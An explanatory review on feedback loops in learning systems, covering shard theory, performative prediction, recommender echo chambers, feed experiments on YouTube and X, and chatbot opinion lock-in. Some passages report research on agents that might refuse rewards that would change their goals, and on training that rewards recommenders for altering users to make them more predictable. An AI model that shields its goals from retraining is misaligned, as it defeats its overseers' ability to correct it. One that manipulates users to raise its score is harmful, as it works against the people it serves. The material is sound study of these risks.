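*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that an agent rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin will probably come to pursue tidiness, not reward. The argument assumes that reward mainly works by strengthening the computations that led to it. The mathematics of policy gradients gives this some support, because each update raises or lowers the probability of actions the policy already takes, and the policy need not represent reward. But the mathematics does not determine which goal a network will learn. Turner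 later limited the essay's claims to methods that do not use a model of the environment, such as policy gradients, and corrected its statement that these methods always reinforce the computations that came before a reward.

The agents in the grid prefer whichever reward function is easiest to satisfy, because their designers built them to maximise whatever they end up learning. Under Turner's prediction, by contrast, an agent that has come to pursue tidiness would refuse an easier reward if accepting it would later make the agent stop tidying.

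The argument also depends on early dispositions lasting. Brown and Young tested this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), using agents that learned to reach a coloured shape in a maze. Twelve agents trained on a single goal, such as a red cross, and 96 then trained on a second goal. The researchers put every agent in mazes that contained two objects and recorded which one it reached first, with 100 mazes for each of 276 pairs of objects. The choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object predicted an agent's more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs.

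After the second stage, agents still favoured features of their first goal, even when the second goal lacked them. When both goals shared a feature, such as shape, the agents valued that feature more and learned to value the second goal's new feature much less. Reversing the order of the two goals could significantly change an agent's final preferences.

This is good evidence that early goals can persist and interfere with later ones, at least in small networks. It does not show that agents steer themselves towards experiences that strengthen their goals, because the researchers chose both goals and generated all the training mazes. A direct test would let agents with different first goals choose their later mazes, then train matching agents on the same mazes without letting them choose.

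For this last step, shard theorists rely mostly on human examples. Udell imagines a student who turns down a place at a prestigious law school for fear of becoming more selfish. According to shard theory, the student's existing values lead the student to avoid rewards that would strengthen a competing value. A simpler account is that the student foresees becoming more selfish and dislikes the prospect. Udell wrote that the necessary experiments had not been done yet and that the theory would probably turn out to be wrong.

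### Objections to the shard-theory argument

Critics have pointed out that the theory does not define a shard precisely or give a procedure for finding one in a network. The loop would also favour dispositions that lead to their own reinforcement. A learner disposed to seek lollipops gets further rewards for seeking them, but a disposition never to harm anyone does not lead to any particular rewarding event. If values last because they bring about their own reinforcement, it is unclear how prohibitions would survive.

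Another objection is that varied training should select for agents that pursue the training goal itself. Turner replies that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal is the only red object in every maze, an agent that pursues red things earns the same reward as one that pursues the goal. This reply weakens as training becomes more varied, because fewer features accompany the reward in every environment. *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* accepts that specialised habits can work well in many settings, but argues that if training moves between many complex and very different environments, a strong enough agent will represent the training goal explicitly and pursue it.

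Early dispositions could still persist if the agent never tries the alternatives. Turner notes that the theorems that guarantee reinforcement learning finds the best policy assume more exploration than a realistic agent could survive. But developers can supply much of the missing experience through demonstrations and other training data.

Broad training data also limit how far an agent can control its own experience. In a simple model, an agent can do two equally rewarding tasks, and picks each with a probability equal to that task's share of the agent's past rewards. Suppose that, by chance, nine of its first ten rewards came from one task. If the agent always chooses for itself, that task's expected share stays at 90 per cent. If a trainer assigns a fraction c of the tasks, split equally between the two, the expected excess over 50 per cent shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−c), where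 N is the number of rewards so far. After 1,000 rewards, the favoured task's expected share is about 75 per cent if the trainer assigns a tenth of the tasks, and 54 per cent if the trainer assigns half.

The model assumes that an established preference does not interfere with learning a new one. But Brown and Young's agents showed such interference when their two goals shared a feature, so real preferences might fade more slowly than in the model.

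How much control an agent has over its experience depends on the type of training. In supervised learning, as Udell notes, a model's outputs do not affect what it sees next. When developers train a language model on a fixed list of mathematics problems, it influences which solutions it learns from but not which problems it receives. A model that works for hours as an agent has more control, because its early actions determine much of what it encounters later in the task, but its developers still choose the tasks.

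## Recommendations and predictions that change people

The video service in the opening example was wrong about its subscriber, but she did not change. Other systems change the people they make predictions about. Those people may come to fit the model, which then makes accurate predictions partly because of its own influence.

### A prediction that helps to cause its outcome

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses this effect mathematically. The earlier lending example illustrates it, since charging a borrower higher interest makes default more likely.

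Suppose a lender predicts a single default rate, p, for a group of similar applicants and sets their interest rate accordingly. One in ten would default even on the cheapest loan, and the extra interest raises the actual default rate to

0.1 + 0.5p.

The lender trains its first model on old records of cheap loans, so the model predicts a rate of 0.10. The lender then retrains it on the results of each round.

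| Model | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0.175 |
| Third | 0.175 | 0.1875 |
| After many rounds | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The prediction of 0.20 is accurate, but the prediction itself causes half of the risk. The lender cannot see this in its recent records, because every borrower in them paid the higher interest. To find out, the lender could offer the cheapest loan to some applicants chosen at random, about 10 per cent of whom would default.

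### Stable predictions and best predictions

Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with settings θ. The performative risk of the model is its average loss on those data:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ),

where ℓ is the loss, a measure of prediction error. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model again. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

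A stable model need not be optimal. If the lender measures error by the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 for repayment), the expected loss is 0.1 + 0.3p. This is 0.16 at the stable prediction of 0.20 but only 0.10 at a prediction of zero. Predicting zero therefore gives the lowest expected loss, even though one borrower in ten then defaults. It understates the risk, but it makes borrowers' behaviour more uniform and so easier to predict.

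The optimal model can also exaggerate. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with two groups of people, illustrated here with specific numbers. Without any prediction, an event would happen to 70 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other. Predictions of 0.5 + θ and 0.5 − θ change the actual rates to 0.7 + 0.2θ and 0.3 − 0.2θ. The stable model predicts 75 and 25 per cent, which match the actual rates that result. The optimal model predicts 83 and 17 per cent, but the actual rates are about 77 and 23. It has a slightly lower loss because its exaggeration pushes the groups' rates further apart, which makes each person's outcome easier to predict.

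"Optimal" here means only that the model minimises prediction error. The lender's optimal model also happens to minimise defaults, but the one in the second example widens a difference between groups, which perhaps nobody wants.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity of the data to the model is ε, meaning that when the model's settings change, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε times the size of that change. The minimum curvature of the loss is γ. When the loss is strongly curved, a slight shift in the data changes the best-fitting model only slightly. The number β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

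For the lender's squared loss, γ and β are both 2, so ε must be below 1. Here ε is 0.5, so each round halves the remaining distance. If borrowers were more sensitive to interest and the default rate were 0.1 + 1.2p, the predictions would rise from 0.10 to 0.22, 0.36, 0.54, 0.74 and 0.99. They would stop rising only at 1, when the lender correctly predicted that every borrower would default.

Predictions can also be self-defeating. Suppose an app forecasts a probability p of a traffic jam on a road, and drivers avoid the road when the forecast is high, so that the actual probability is 1 − p. If the app forecasts 0.2, jams occur 80 per cent of the time. The retrained model then forecasts 0.8, jams occur 20 per cent of the time, and the forecasts alternate for ever without reaching the stable value of 0.5.

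Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest round alone. If the traffic app used equal amounts of data from the last two rounds, its forecasts would go from 0.2 to 0.8, 0.5, 0.35, 0.58 and 0.54, settling towards 0.5. Fybish and Susnjak report that repeated retraining can also stabilize with neural networks.

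Under similar assumptions, the stable and optimal models differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how quickly the loss changes with the data. Retraining therefore ends close to the optimum if predictions have little effect on people. This bound loosens as the effect grows. In the lender's case, the bound is 0.5, but the two predictions are only 0.2 apart.

### Interests that drift with exposure

This framework assumes that a model always produces the same data, however long it has been in use. But a viewer's interests may depend on everything she has watched before. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, modelled this possibility. (They are not the researchers who studied one-sided feedback in lending.)

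In their simulation, a number μ represents a user's interest in an item, and the user clicks on the item with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). A click raises μ by a small step δ, and seeing the item without clicking lowers it by the same amount. A user with μ = 1 clicks 73 per cent of the time, so her interest rises by an average of 0.46δ each time the item appears. If μ = −1, her interest falls by the same average amount each time. Small initial likes and dislikes therefore tend to grow.

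Jiang and colleagues use "echo chamber" for the way repeated exposure reinforces a user's interest or lack of interest, and "filter bubble" only for the recommender's selection of limited content. To study the echo chamber separately, they consider a system that shows the same item repeatedly, so the recommender makes no choices.

They define two kinds of runaway change, or degeneracy. A user's interests are weakly degenerate if, with probability 1, their distance from the starting point exceeds every limit at some time:

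lim sup ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞.

The interests may come back in between. In strong degeneracy, the distance itself tends to infinity, so they eventually leave any given range for good.

Weak degeneracy requires only that there be some level above which interest always has a chance of rising and below which it always has a chance of falling. An interest that moved up or down by a coin toss would qualify, so weak degeneracy is not evidence of reinforcement. Strong degeneracy also requires that the steps have a maximum size and that very high or low interests move further out, on average, by at least some fixed amount. The click rule has this property if δ is positive. Some items in the simulation had a negative δ, meaning that a click reduced the user's interest, and for those the rule pulls interest back towards zero.

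### What slows the drift

The theorems apply to items that a system keeps showing for ever. The recommender influences the speed of the drift by deciding how often each item appears. Jiang and colleagues simulated a user who saw five items at a time from a pool of 100, for 5,000 steps. They compared five recommenders, listed here from the fastest drift to the slowest:

| Recommender | How it chose items |
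|---|---|
| Optimal oracle | Largest δ |
| Oracle | Highest current interest, which it knew exactly |
| Thompson sampling | Random draws from its beliefs about each item |
| Upper confidence bound | Highest plausible click rate, with untried items first |
| Random | Equal chance for every item |

All except the random recommender soon concentrated on about five items. The random one also changed the user's interests, but much more slowly.

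Adding new items to the pool limited the drift for some recommenders. With a fixed pool, at least one item must appear infinitely often. If the pool grows at least in proportion to time, the system can limit how often it shows each item. In the simulations, this growth rate stopped the drift under Thompson sampling. Slower growth was enough for the random recommender and nearly enough for the upper-confidence-bound method. The two oracles kept pushing interests to extremes at every growth rate tested, because they ignored new items that did not already rank highest.

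A small amount of random exploration sped up the ordinary oracle's drift, because the recommender came across items with a larger δ than its usual choices. Adding more exploration then slowed the drift. Exploration can therefore correct a recommender's estimates of a user's tastes, but if those tastes respond to exposure, it can also find the items that change them most.

The results depend on how users respond. In the model, nothing outside the platform affects users' interests, and an interest stays the same while its item is not shown. Users and items are also treated as independent of one another. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that researchers cannot observe interests directly and would need a good substitute for them to test the theory.

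### When training rewards a system for changing its users

In this model, most of the recommenders change the user only as a side effect of choosing what she likes. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when training would reward a system for the change itself. A recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. It might do the latter by changing their interests or by driving away those who are hard to predict.

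A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour would improve its score. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive hidden if the training method does not teach the behaviour. Ordinary training adjusts a recommender to reduce its error on the current user, so it does not reward choices that make next month's users easier to predict. But changing the training method can reveal the incentive, even if the designers still calculate the score in the same way.

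They tested this with population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent and randomly changes training settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still trains only on its immediate results, but the replacement step selects learners whose earlier actions have improved their current scores.

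In one test, an agent repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting raised its current reward by 0.5 but lowered its next reward by 1. An agent trained only on its current reward should defect, and with the basic training method it did. With population-based training, agents often learned to cooperate, especially in large populations with short intervals between replacements. A second test, on predicting numbers, gave similar results. Predicting one number badly made another easier to predict later, and population-based training could teach a program to do this.

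An outer procedure is not always necessary. In three of five runs, a Q-learning agent trained only on its current reward cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time. The agent usually repeated its last action, so it tended to cooperate just after cooperating, when rewards were higher. It therefore credited its current choice with a benefit that came from the previous one.

The researchers then simulated a news recommender. Showing an article increased a user's interest in similar ones, and people used the service more if they liked what it put at the top. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, and the users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. The audience usually ended up as a single type of user, with or without this training. Above 60 per cent accuracy, recommenders from population-based training had changed their users more than equally accurate ones trained in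 the ordinary way.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner would benefit from its earlier actions. This worked well in the two simple tests but not in the news simulation.

The simulation's rules guaranteed that recommendations would change users, so it shows only how the training method can increase the effect. The same thing could happen at a company that tries several recommenders for a month each and keeps the one whose users watch the most in the final week. Even if each version trains only on immediate clicks, the company may select the one that changed its users' habits most.

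### Experiments with YouTube videos

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether real people change this way. They built a website that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments with a total of 8,883 participants in the United States. The first used videos about gun control, and the others used videos about the minimum wage.

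In the first three experiments, participants answered questions about their political views and returned about a week later to watch videos. After the first video, they chose each new one from four recommendations, watching up to five in total. The researchers used real YouTube recommendations but varied the mix at random. In the slanted version, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video just watched, and in the balanced version two did. Participants spent an average of 23 minutes on the site, then answered the political questions again.

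The recommendations changed what people watched. With the slanted version, the share of liberal videos was 6 percentage points higher among liberals and 12 points lower among conservatives. Most of the change probably reflects which videos were offered, since random choices would have produced a difference of about 12 points.

Political views hardly changed. The researchers scored them from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and the first three experiments were large enough to reliably detect differences of 0.02 to 0.04. The only two significant effects were in the third experiment, where the slanted version made views more conservative by 0.03 among conservatives and by 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video.

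A comparison among moderates suggests that the method could detect persuasion. The researchers randomly assigned each moderate a liberal or conservative first video. When the recommendations were slanted, those who started with a conservative video ended up with slightly more conservative views than those who started with a liberal one.

The fourth experiment tested the idea that recommendations lead people to more and more extreme material. Participants watched a fixed series of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The series that became more extreme had no detectable effect on participants' opinions compared with the one that stayed level.

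Liu and colleagues note that they could not rule out effects from months or years of use, or effects on a small group of susceptible people. Views on other issues might also be easier to change. The recommendations depended on the last video but not on a participant's viewing history, and no model learned from the participants' choices. The experiments therefore tested whether brief exposure to slanted recommendations changes people's views, but not how a recommender and its users adapt to each other over a long time.

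### A longer experiment on X

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,965 US users of the social network X for about seven weeks in 2023. X offered two feeds. One showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. The other showed posts chosen and ordered by an algorithm, including posts from accounts the user didn't follow. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one feed and paid them to stay on it.

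Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved some opinions in a conservative direction. Of those who switched, 25.2 per cent considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The two groups differed by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. The algorithm had no detectable effect on party identification or on hostility between supporters of different parties.

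Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect on political opinions. The accounts people followed may help explain why. The algorithm promoted conservative content, and people who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative political activists. They kept following these accounts after the algorithm was off, so the posts would still appear in a chronological feed.

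This could explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on political attitudes from replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. If an algorithm has already changed whom people follow, turning it off does not restore their original feed. However, only 24 per cent of participants on X had been using the chronological feed, which was not the default. They may have differed from other users in ways that made them respond more strongly. X also differs from Facebook and Instagram in its content and its algorithm.

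The experiment is evidence of lasting influence, but not necessarily of self-reinforcement. The algorithm favoured conservative content overall, which is different from giving each person more of what they already believe. Gauthier and colleagues also did not test whether the changes in users' behaviour made the algorithm recommend still more conservative content.

### Three meanings of "filter bubble"

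Researchers disagree about filter bubbles partly because they use the term to mean different things. In *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, Albert, Leysen and colleagues analysed 40 studies and found that researchers were measuring three things. Some measured how narrow the recommendations were, some measured how narrow the range of what users clicked on or consumed was, and others measured whether users' preferences became stronger or changed over time.

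An experiment can therefore be evidence of a filter bubble in one sense of the term but not in another. The table applies the three categories to the two experiments.

| What researchers measure | YouTube videos | X |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | The researchers made them more one-sided | The algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted traditional media |
| Behaviour | People watched more videos from one side | People who switched to the algorithm followed more conservative accounts |
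| Preferences or opinions | Little short-term change | Some opinions moved after people switched to the algorithm |

The simulations of shopping and music described earlier mainly concern the second category, since they measured how varied people's purchases and listening were. Albert and colleagues place the model by Jiang and colleagues in the third, although Jiang and colleagues use "filter bubble" only for the limited selection of content. That model is consistent with a finding that recommendations are varied, and with a finding that 23 minutes of slanted videos leave political opinions unchanged.

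The review also distinguishes filter bubbles of the third kind, which the recommender mainly causes, from echo chambers, which form mainly because people choose agreeable content or company for themselves. The outcome can look the same, so telling them apart requires an experiment that changes the recommendations and leaves people free to choose.

### People and chatbots that learn from each other

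A chatbot gives many people answers from the same model, so it could make their opinions more alike even without adapting to each person. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that this could become a loop in which language models learn from what people write, influence their users' beliefs, and then learn from what those users write next. Lock-in is a state in which a set of beliefs is dominant and persistent and the alternatives have largely disappeared.

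In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people estimate an unknown quantity. In each round, every person takes a new measurement, with some random error, and combines all their measurements so far with the AI's latest estimate. The AI, in turn, combines the people's estimates. Each side treats the other's estimates as independent evidence, although those estimates partly reflect its own earlier ones, so both sides count the same measurements repeatedly.

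The number λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 0 means ignoring the other side, and 1 means trusting it as much as oneself. Qiu and colleagues proved that the group becomes locked into a false estimate, with probability 1, if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

Suppose there are 100 people and both weights are 0.2. The left side is then 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, so confidence quadruples each time it passes from the people to the AI and back. After ten such exchanges, the confidence from the earliest measurements has grown about a millionfold. New measurements add confidence only at a steady rate, so they soon have almost no influence. If both weights were 0.05, the left side would be 0.25. Confidence would then shrink to a quarter on each round trip, and the group would converge on the truth.

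"False" here means only that the final estimate is not exactly right. That estimate depends mainly on the group's early measurements, and an average of many independent measurements can be quite accurate. If each of 100 people makes a typical error of 10, the average of their first measurements has a typical error of only 1. The theorem proves that confidence grows without justification and that new evidence stops mattering, but not that the group ends up far from the truth. The error could be much larger if everyone's early evidence were biased in the same direction, but the model rules out such bias.

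Qiu and colleagues note that the model also leaves out ways of correcting the error, such as human fact-checking and AI abilities that do not come from human opinions. They add that the threshold may be harder to reach in large groups than the formula suggests, because people tend to give less weight to each opinion as a group grows.

### Simulated users and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues used the language model GPT-4.1-Nano to simulate how the loop might work with opinions expressed in words. The model played 100 people and an authority they consulted. The authority summarized everyone's opinions, and the simulated people then revised their views. They discussed four topics from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. On every topic, opinions became more alike and ended up near one extreme.

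The simulation shows that such a loop can produce agreement without new evidence. It is weak evidence about people, because one language model played every part and the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority. The model's tendencies may also have made the opinions extreme.

Qiu and colleagues then looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned and arranged them in a tree of related topics. They measured diversity mainly by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be in this tree. They focused mostly on concepts about morality, politics and religion.

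They first tested whether diversity fell over time. On their main measure, it fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. They then tested whether the trend turned downwards when the website switched to a new version of a model, which might have learned from more recent human data. On the main measure, it did at all three switches they could study. Other measures gave less consistent results, especially for the last version of GPT-3.5.

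A further analysis followed the most active 1 per cent of users and controlled for differences between them, the date, the language and other factors. All six measures of diversity were lower after updates, but only two of the decreases were statistically significant. The decrease in the main measure was just short of significance (p = 0.07).

The method assumes that other influences change smoothly, so if the trend changes suddenly at an update, the update probably caused it. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that something else could have changed at the same time, and that they do not know why diversity fell. They call the evidence preliminary.

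Even if the updates caused the falls, this would not establish the whole loop. A new version may lead people to use a chatbot for different tasks, which would change the concepts in their messages without changing their beliefs. It may also behave differently for reasons unrelated to what earlier users wrote. The data do not show whether the new versions learned from writing that the old ones had influenced, or whether any users' beliefs became less accurate.

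Qiu and colleagues recommend randomised experiments, which chatbot companies are best placed to run. Outside researchers could use a browser extension to alter a chatbot's answers for some users and measure the effect on their beliefs. A company could also test how users affect the chatbot by training two otherwise identical models, one on data that includes recent user conversations and one on data that doesn't, and assigning people to them at random. Google's researchers separated training data in a similar way to measure the value of exploration.
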